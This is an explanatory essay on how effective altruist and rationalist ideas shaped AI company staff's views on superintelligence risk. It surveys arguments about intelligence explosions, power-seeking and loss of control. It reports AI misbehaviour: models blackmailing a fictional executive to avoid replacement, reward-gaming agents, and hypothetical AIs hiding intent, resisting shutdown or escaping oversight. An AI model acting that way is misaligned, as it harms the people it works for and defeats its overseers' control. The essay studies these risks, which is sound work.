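# Effective altruist and rationalist beliefs about superintelligence among AI company staff, and their influence on the debate about AI risk

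## Effective altruism, the rationalist community and the AI companies

In September 2026, two senior researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Both were responding to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that AI developers in general believe their technology could do this. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity.

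People who build AI have talked like this for years, and they took many of their arguments and much of their vocabulary from two small, overlapping movements. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with money and careers. The rationalist community developed around the internet forum LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. It is unrelated to the philosophical school of the same name.

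### Effective altruism and longtermism

The moral argument behind effective altruism is several decades older than the movement. In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a child who is drowning in a pond. Wading in would ruin the passer-by's clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that this is no excuse for walking on. Singer saw little reason for distance to cancel the duty to prevent a death at a modest cost, so he concluded that people in rich countries ought to give up far more than they do for strangers in poor ones. Some philosophers and donors disagree because they think people owe more to those near them. Anyone who accepts the argument has to find out which donations save lives and at what price.

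Eight friends who worked in finance ran into that problem as donors. They researched charities in their spare time and asked private foundations for help, but the foundations refused, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do per dollar. The amount of good a dollar does can vary greatly. According to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's own forum, insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while the US and British governments will typically spend over $1 million to save one.

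In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Within a year it had 64 members and $21 million in pledges, and its membership later passed 9,600. The term "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a sister charity that gives career advice, needed a name for their umbrella organisation.

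Effective altruists compare causes as well as charities. They look for large problems that other people neglect and that extra effort could help solve. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, named its three big causes in an AFP explainer that The Standard carried in October 2026: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. He called the third, which includes risk from AI, the most controversial.

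Effective altruists prioritize catastrophic risk in large part because of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in moral decisions. Singer argued that a life counts the same however far away it is, and longtermists extend his argument to people who will live in the future.

An invented example shows how much difference counting future people makes. Suppose a research programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the programme would save 8,000 lives on average, and at $5,500 a life it beats bednets if it costs less than $44 million. If we also count a trillion future people, the same programme saves about a million lives on average and beats bednets at any cost up to about $5.5 billion. Both results depend on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure in the way that GiveWell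 can check deaths from malaria. People willing to act on such estimates tend to move towards AI, but distrust of them is a good reason to stay with bednets.

AI safety also appealed to effective altruists because it was neglected. When *What is effective altruism?* was written, only a couple of hundred researchers were working on keeping advanced AI in line with human values, while tens of thousands were making AI more powerful.

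*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, analysed about 1,850 responses from effective altruists. Global health and poverty had been the clear favourite in 2015, but by 2024 AI risk had drawn level, with 35% of respondents calling it a top priority and 30% saying the same of global health. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to helping people alive now, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, while the less engaged gave 30%. AI is therefore a leading cause among effective altruists, especially the more engaged, but a great many of them spend their time and money on global health or animal welfare.

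Survey respondents also fell into two camps on longtermism, the view that the very long-term future matters most. Average agreement with it fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while the priority given to AI risk kept rising. One reader of the survey suggested that if AI could kill everyone within ten years, concern for people already alive is enough reason to prioritize AI risk. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the category's label explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about the next decade might well have chosen it. The team's stronger evidence is that respondents who agreed that the long-term future matters most also tended to rank AI higher.

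### The rationalist community

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky gained a wider following through essays about how to think, published from 2006, at first on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 created LessWrong, where readers could also write. Over the same years Yudkowsky was warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, so people who came for advice on reasoning also met the argument about AI. Others came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, including more than a quarter of the LessWrong users who answered a question in 2023 about how they had found the site.

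Two habits mark the community. Rationalists look for biases in their own thinking, such as the tendency to feel about as good after helping 100 people as after helping 1,000. They also state beliefs as probabilities and try to revise them by Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false

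Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI model is deceiving its developers puts the odds at 1 to 9. If a test then gives a result that is three times as likely from a deceptive model as from an honest one, Bayes' rule raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The rule keeps a person's estimates consistent, but it does not supply the starting estimate. For an event that has never happened, such as human extinction, two careful people can start with very different estimates and continue to disagree.

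### What the terms mean

The habit of putting numbers on beliefs produced the best-known jargon in this debate, p(doom), which means a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures estimate different things. Hubinger's 10% is the chance that everyone dies within a decade, whereas Amodei's phrase has no date and could cover outcomes that most people survive.

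Part of the looseness comes from the term "existential risk", which covers the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. It would include an outcome in which people survive but have no more control over their future than chimpanzees have over theirs.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. AI companies currently do this imperfectly. Marks, quoted by Nolan, says researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The worry about superintelligence is that these methods may not be enough to align a system that can outthink the researchers using them.

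These terms help separate three claims that people often conflate: that superintelligence is coming, that it would be catastrophic by default (unless someone solves problems that are still open), and that catastrophe has a substantial probability. A researcher with a p(doom) of 10% accepts the third claim but thinks catastrophe probably won't happen. The number alone does not show whether the researcher thinks catastrophe is the default and trusts others to avert it, or thinks the default is fine but still dislikes a one-in-ten risk.

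### Where the movements meet and part

Effective altruism is a moral programme and rationalism is a programme for reasoning, so a person can take up one without the other. Someone can give a tenth of their income to malaria charities, for example, without knowing Bayes' rule. But the two groups began to converge in the late 2000s, and came to share members, a preference for quantitative arguments, and the belief that preventing human extinction should be among the highest priorities.

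The rationalist and effective altruism communities overlap heavily but far from completely. Among about 540 users of the rationalist forum LessWrong who answered a 2023 survey, 28% considered themselves members of the effective altruism community, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. Nearly two thirds leaned towards judging actions by their consequences, a view that suits effective altruism's quantitative approach. Only about one in six worked or studied in AI. The respondents were volunteers and probably keener on the forum than the average reader, but even they named its AI content among both the best and the worst things about it.

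The rationalists closest to Yudkowsky are more pessimistic about AI than effective altruists are. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In 2020 Ord, who comes from the philosophical side of effective altruism, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. Both men have readers in both movements, and many people in each disagree with them.

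Many who work on the problem full time now belong to a third group, the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, funders, policy staff and forum writers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from AI. It draws on both movements but is distinct from them. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a gathering of its leaders gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of EA-type views, and had then given them memos advocating those views. The commenter guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about such risks. The 25% estimate is therefore best read as the opinion of one influential group.

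Concern about human extinction extends well beyond these groups. When AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

### The frontier companies

The companies that train the most capable models differ widely in how close they are to the two movements. Anthropic is the closest. It employs Karnofsky of GiveWell, and several of its leading figures, including Amodei, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly to guard against dangerous AI and has employed people from both movements, but Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Google DeepMind's most visible ties are through its safety researchers, as people from effective altruism helped to start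 alignment teams there and at OpenAI. Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and praised MacAskill's book on longtermism, but never joined the movement. Meta has the loosest ties of the five, although some of its senior researchers signed a July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI development.

Only one rough count compares the companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, and the location made it harder for staff at London-based DeepMind to attend. These two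 points don't explain a gap this large. But the Anthropic registrants, three of whom were recruiters, were a small fraction of the company's thousands of employees.

Attendance and labels are also incomplete evidence of who holds these beliefs. Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism, despite the pledge, and people have reasons to avoid the name. Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's most famous donor, was sentenced in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud, and many in the Trump administration blame the movement for exaggerated fears about AI. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary on the company's stock market debut that November, describes some of its newly rich staff as effective altruists "hiding in plain sight". Such an accusation is almost impossible to test, because a person can hold every belief in this section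 without using the name, and can fear AI without having encountered either movement.

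## The argument that superintelligence would be catastrophic

People have worried about losing control of thinking machines for about as long as they have had computers. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected such machines to outstrip human powers quickly and, at some stage, to take control (cited in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good suggested how this might happen. He foresaw an "explosion" once machines could design better machines, and thought it could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

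The modern argument adds four claims to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion: that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain power, that developers may fail to instil the goals they intend, and that people may then be unable to take back control. Critics have disputed each of these claims.

### The intelligence explosion

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good nevertheless opened the paper by claiming that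 human survival depended on building such a machine early.

A machine could keep improving itself forever without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a simple example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If the first improvement adds half the machine's starting intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machine will never exceed twice its starting intelligence, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 2.

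The time between generations also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out when growth reaches a mathematical singularity, a date at which capability becomes infinite. The gains must add up to infinity while the times between them add up to a finite total. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If every generation takes a year, there is no singularity, however big the gains get. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, but the same arithmetic explains why people who expect an explosion care so much whether AI is shortening the research cycle.

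The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth could stay so fast for so long. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because the industry spent far more on research. Rapid growth also tends to level off. A 1960 extrapolation had the world's population becoming infinite in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

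But AI that does research also adds to the supply of researchers, which drug companies in the 1950s could not do at will. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to work out from data on recent progress whether this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The model holds the number of human researchers and chips fixed while AI improves in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but still can't do certain tasks, the humans who do them limit progress. If it can do nearly everything but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more and more work.

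Each kind of improvement has a rate of return:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much of any extra research effort is not lost to duplication. Each advance in AI raises efficiency at a rate η and shrinks the share of tasks only humans can do at a rate μ, while σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. A return above 1 means that doubling all the research done so far more than doubles what it produces, so progress drives faster progress. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

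Tadepalli puts capability returns at 3.45, partly because the length of task that frontier models can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which varied the uncertain inputs. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that speed. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could stop a predicted explosion.

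Still, the model is a better reply to Thorstad than Good could have given, because it assumes that ideas get harder to find and still produces an explosion about half the time. AI companies also report that their AI models already speed up their research, which is a weak form of Good's loop, but nobody has shown that the loop could sustain itself without more chips or people.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise work around it. They argue that AI methods may improve quickly but will affect the world only as fast as institutions adopt them. This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI research, because the companies that build the models are also their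 keenest users and have little to reorganise. The rest of the case for catastrophe also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since the question of what goals a superintelligent AI had would still arise if it took thirty years to develop.

### Whether intelligence brings good goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have any amount of that skill while its only final goal was to calculate digits of pi or make paperclips.

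Some philosophers reply that there are moral facts, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and act on them. Bostrom can accept that moral facts exist, because a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp morality or be moved by it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives the example of an AI built to try to lose at chess. Making the AI more intelligent would not lead it to see that it ought to win.

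A better objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, and developers do not pick goals at random from everything possible. They train models on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for being helpful, which may make humane goals far more likely than a goal like maximizing paperclips. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence and goals could be strongly correlated in practice even if they can vary independently in principle. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a deliberately narrow version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This version is enough to rule out assuming that intelligence guarantees morality, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

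### Why most goals might lead to a search for power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi would not be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims are useful for so many final goals. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, getting better technology and acquiring resources.

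The pi machine can calculate more digits if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal and if it has more computers. Humans could switch it off, and they take up land and energy that it could use for computers. So it has reasons to remove them, without any malice. Even a modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it goes on acquiring resources so that it can keep recounting them and become slightly more certain that there are 32.

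The best objection to this step is in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He points out that money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and an agent can pursue power without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. The argument works only if a superintelligence would go that far, but its defenders have mostly given reasons to think that power would be useful to it.

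In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the idea more rigorously with a mathematical proof. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it could settle. If we shuffle the values of these four outcomes at random, shutdown is best in only one case in four. Turner's theorems show more generally that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, it is better to keep more options open than to shut down, which leaves none.

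Thorstad answers by imagining Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. Dreamland contains more options than the room does, so by the same counting argument most agents would go there and stay. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If agents would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Either way, the theorems do not show that a real AI would disempower humanity.

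This seems right, and it makes the argument depend more on its next step. Thorstad's values keep him from robbing the bank because they outweigh the money. If developers can reliably give an AI such values, it can find power useful without being dangerous. If they can't, the bank robber is a much better comparison.

### Whether alignment is hard

Researchers have many examples of AI learning something other than what they meant to teach. Thorstad describes several, including an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for seeing as few dry ones as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers placed it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The first agent's reward was wrong, while the second had a suitable reward but learned a goal that matched it only during training.

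Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think this problem is fatal with present methods. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they stress that developers grow modern AI rather than design it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and do not choose its eventual preferences. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. That would have been hard to predict from the training, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of a superintelligence to be just as surprising and much less compatible with human life.

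But the tomato and key agents were very simple, and modern language models understand people well. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and explained why that would be wrong. A system that understands instructions in context is far less likely to do something monstrous because an instruction was badly worded. Older versions of the argument often neglected this.

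But a system can know what people want without sharing their goals. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system would understand what its testers were looking for whatever its own goals were, so good answers are weaker evidence of good goals than they appear. In a test Anthropic published in June 2025, leading models acted as email agents at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, in some cases after noting in their reasoning that it was unethical. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and blackmail is far less extreme than trying to take over the world. Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that only primitive systems misbehave or that moral understanding is enough to prevent misbehavior.

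Nobody knows how these problems will scale. Wider training might remove strange goals, as Thorstad expects, or teach models to hide them. Carlsmith leaned slightly towards optimism in 2021, partly because developers might make a lot of progress by training hard against every power grab they could observe.

### Losing control

A misaligned AI would be catastrophic only if people deployed it and then couldn't stop it. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns these two conditions. They distinguish intelligence from power and argue that people can keep a system under control without being sure of its goals, as they already do with employees and software. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it, require human approval for important actions and use other AI to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something vital before it had proved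 reliable in less important work.

Carlsmith agrees that companies have little reason to deploy AI that is obviously failing, but argues that the danger comes from systems that work very well. Suppose scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory and pay them in food to solve problems. The chimps can design vaccines and win elections for their clients. They don't especially care about humans, but they cooperate because it gets them fed. Once a pandemic starts, or a rival country begins to use its own chimps, it becomes very hard to keep them locked up, and each new job gives them more chances to get what they want without cooperating. An AI that wanted to be deployed would also have good reason to do well at the less important work that Narayanan and Kapoor want it to do first.

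Competition makes this worse, since a company that spends longer on safety may lose to one that doesn't. Carlsmith notes, however, that drug companies also compete fiercely, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits prevent a race to the bottom on safety. He adds that smaller failures might frighten governments and companies into acting before a large one happens.

Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in such warnings. They argue that a superintelligence able to defeat humanity would not try until it expected to succeed, so engineers must get alignment right the first time they build such a system, using methods they could test only on weaker ones. This argument depends heavily on how suddenly AI becomes that strong. If it happens over many years, with many systems monitoring one another, people should have chances to learn from mistakes. They may have none if it happens in a few months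 inside one company, and in that case Tadepalli's estimate of roughly even odds of an intelligence explosion matters a great deal.

### Three beliefs that people run together

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) looked back on seven years of studying these questions and recalled the shorthand a colleague or team used for them: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Each part can be true without the next, and people who agree on one often disagree on the others.

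The belief that superintelligence is coming is the most widely shared in the industry, and people can hold it without fearing superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and promised everyone a personal version. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that it is coming, at least if it means a machine that would hopelessly outmatch even people with their own AI tools.

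Yudkowsky and Soares hold that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence, but they think it can still be avoided. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, and they campaign for an international halt to superintelligence development.

Most company staff who have spoken publicly about extinction believe that catastrophe has a substantial probability but is not inevitable. Mint reported that Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", but someone who puts the chance at around 10% expects humanity to survive. Even Coxon, who resigned over the danger, said that the companies' technology "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei's 25% estimate also leaves a good outcome much more likely than a catastrophe. The staff who speak publicly may not be typical of their colleagues, and later surveys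 only partly show what those colleagues believe.

If catastrophe is the default outcome, an extra year of safety research at a company that keeps building is close to useless, and the only sensible policy is to stop. If the chance is one in ten, careful work might cut it to one in twenty, and a person can join an AI company in the hope of helping. Carlsmith did so in November 2025, when he joined Anthropic to work on the character of its model Claude.

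### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is the best-known attempt to quantify the argument. It breaks the argument into six steps and estimates the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid for a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps.

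| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
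| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, but his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. When he tried low and high values for every step, the answers ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

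Events since 2021 have made the claims in the top two rows look more likely. Companies are racing to build AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and those agents are improving fast. Setting both rows to 100% and leaving the other numbers unchanged gives just under 10%, about double the original estimate.

The superforecasters put the overall probability at only 1%, although the table shows that they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment. They expected people to notice and correct the failures long before humanity lost control. So the biggest disagreement is about how institutions would respond to dangerous AI, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority.

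Multiplying a long chain of probabilities can mislead in either direction. People are reluctant to give probabilities as high as 95%, so adding steps tends to make the total too low. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If rogue AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, much would already have gone wrong, and the next failure should seem more likely than it does today. A catastrophe might also happen by a route that skips a step. Soares, who reviewed the report and put the total above 77%, thinks that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires five, each with an 80% chance, humanity has about a one-in-three chance of surviving.

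Listing the conditions for survival instead of doom does not remove the problem, because an author can invent conditions for either just as easily. Carlsmith notes that merging steps into a shorter argument can hide how many separate things have to happen. Small errors also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to below 2%. The superforecasters' estimates for the individual steps multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument, although group averages need not multiply exactly. Multiplying steps is much more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

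### How a small probability comes to dominate

Effective altruists do not need a high p(doom) to make AI a priority. Suppose that a project would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.99%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000

Including the trillion future people from the earlier comparison with bednets raises this to about 100 million, and larger guesses about how many people will live in the future raise it without limit.

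Many people reject the argument at this point. One project will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. With a trillion future people, the two have about the same expected value. With ten trillion, the second is ten times better, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and some of them conclude that we should ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities. Defenders of AI safety usually answer that their case is different because they put the risk itself at 5% or 10%. That is a fair point about the danger, but a project's expected value depends on how much it reduces the risk, and that reduction may well be tiny.

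Nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of extinction, and a project meant to lower the risk by that much could raise it by the same amount, for example if safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. The same multiplication would then give 800,000 expected deaths. Effective altruists reply that a rough estimate is better than leaving the future out, which amounts to giving it a value of zero. This reply justifies looking for good projects, but not being very confident in any one of them.

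Other critics object to counting the trillion future people. Some philosophers hold that we have a duty to improve people's lives but no duty to create more happy people, so those who never come to exist lose nothing. On that view, the estimate falls back to 800,000 lives, which is still large if the reduction in risk of 0.01 percentage points is real.

High risk can also undermine the case for focusing on the long-term future. If humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction in every century, it would survive about nine more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the average to ten, a gain of only one century. To get gains of millions of years, longtermists have to assume that once humanity is safely past the arrival of superintelligence, the risk will fall close to zero and stay there.

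## How forums, career advice and training programmes supply staff

Since the late 2000s, effective altruists and rationalists have made it easier for people convinced by the case for AI catastrophe to move into work on the problem. They run forums, student groups, a careers charity and paid fellowships, and many people who pass through these go on to work on AI safety at charities, in government or at the AI companies. The movement calls these efforts field-building, which the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community.

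The main study of the route is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which the information scientist Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. It opens with an imaginary computer science student in the United States who worries about the ethics of the technology. The student joins a campus group that reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, decides to work on reducing the risks from AI and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. The student stays in the community after joining the company, and still reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings.

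Ahmed had noticed such people at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were tightly clustered but not mainstream, and that she decided to study them in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to make them much more influential. The study used ethnography, the close observation of a group. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed's team observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and analysed the field's research papers.

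They call the people they studied an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and methods of producing knowledge. Cardiologists would qualify too, since they agree that heart disease is worth fighting and broadly agree on what counts as evidence about it. The researchers also claim that in AI safety, recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthen each other.

### How the parts feed one another

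The first of the four places where the study finds this happening is online community-building, which includes forums and career advice. Some curious readers gain a reputation and a career plan there. On LessWrong, an unknown student can become known by writing well, without a degree or a job in the field. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective and admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, mostly by posting good work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Even a professor therefore has to start near the bottom if they have never posted, though newcomers can rise quickly.

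Forecasting turns scattered opinions about AI into dates and probabilities that affect what people do. A student who expects human-level AI in two years has good reason to apply for a twelve-week fellowship instead of beginning a six-year PhD. The people who then join the field write more about how little time is left. The podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes the community as sustained by "its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

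Research papers require trained people and money, and their experiments make an abstract danger easier to picture, as when models in one test blackmailed a fictional executive. The papers give forecasters new evidence, forum users something to argue about and students a topic. They also connect institutions. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, mapped co-authorship of AI safety papers and found that researchers with ties to both academia and industry link the two.

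In a prize competition, a sponsor offers money for essays on a question it chooses. Some entrants may never have written about AI risk before. Winners also get attention and something to list on a fellowship application. The sponsor gets many people to spend weeks on its question, including people who disagree with the sponsor about the answer.

A system like this could spread a mistake efficiently, but it could also correct one, because critics can post on a forum or enter a competition too. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy paid superforecasters whose estimate was far below Carlsmith's and weakened the funder's own case.

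Ahmed's team showed that these routes exist and described how they work, but did not count how many people take them or how many change their minds in the process. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, and told Hendrix that she hoped to convince people who think the community is niche and uncoordinated that they are wrong. This is no reason to dismiss her descriptions, which field-builders' own writing often supports. But the study is better evidence that the community is well connected than that it is coordinated, which is a stronger claim.

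Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, later announced a second project by Ahmed and the same colleagues, on how alignment researchers work. Ahmed has since begun to study the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine, which she discussed in a talk listed on Luma, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says she wanted to understand why work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, gets far more funding than work on the everyday harms of AI.

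### Career advice and the problem of the companies

The careers charity 80,000 Hours has treated AI safety as a priority since 2016 and has focused explicitly on AGI since 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a machine-written reference page. The page puts the charity's readership at more than 10 million and says it reports over 3,000 significant changes of career plan.

The charity 80,000 Hours is interested in AI because of how effective altruists compare causes. One more researcher enlarges a field of 200 people by 0.5% and a field of 20,000 by 0.005%. If the two problems are equally serious and equally tractable, it is better to work in the smaller field. This was a strong argument for working on keeping advanced AI safe when only a couple of hundred people did so. The argument weakens as the field grows, and the field has grown partly because 80,000 Hours gave this advice.

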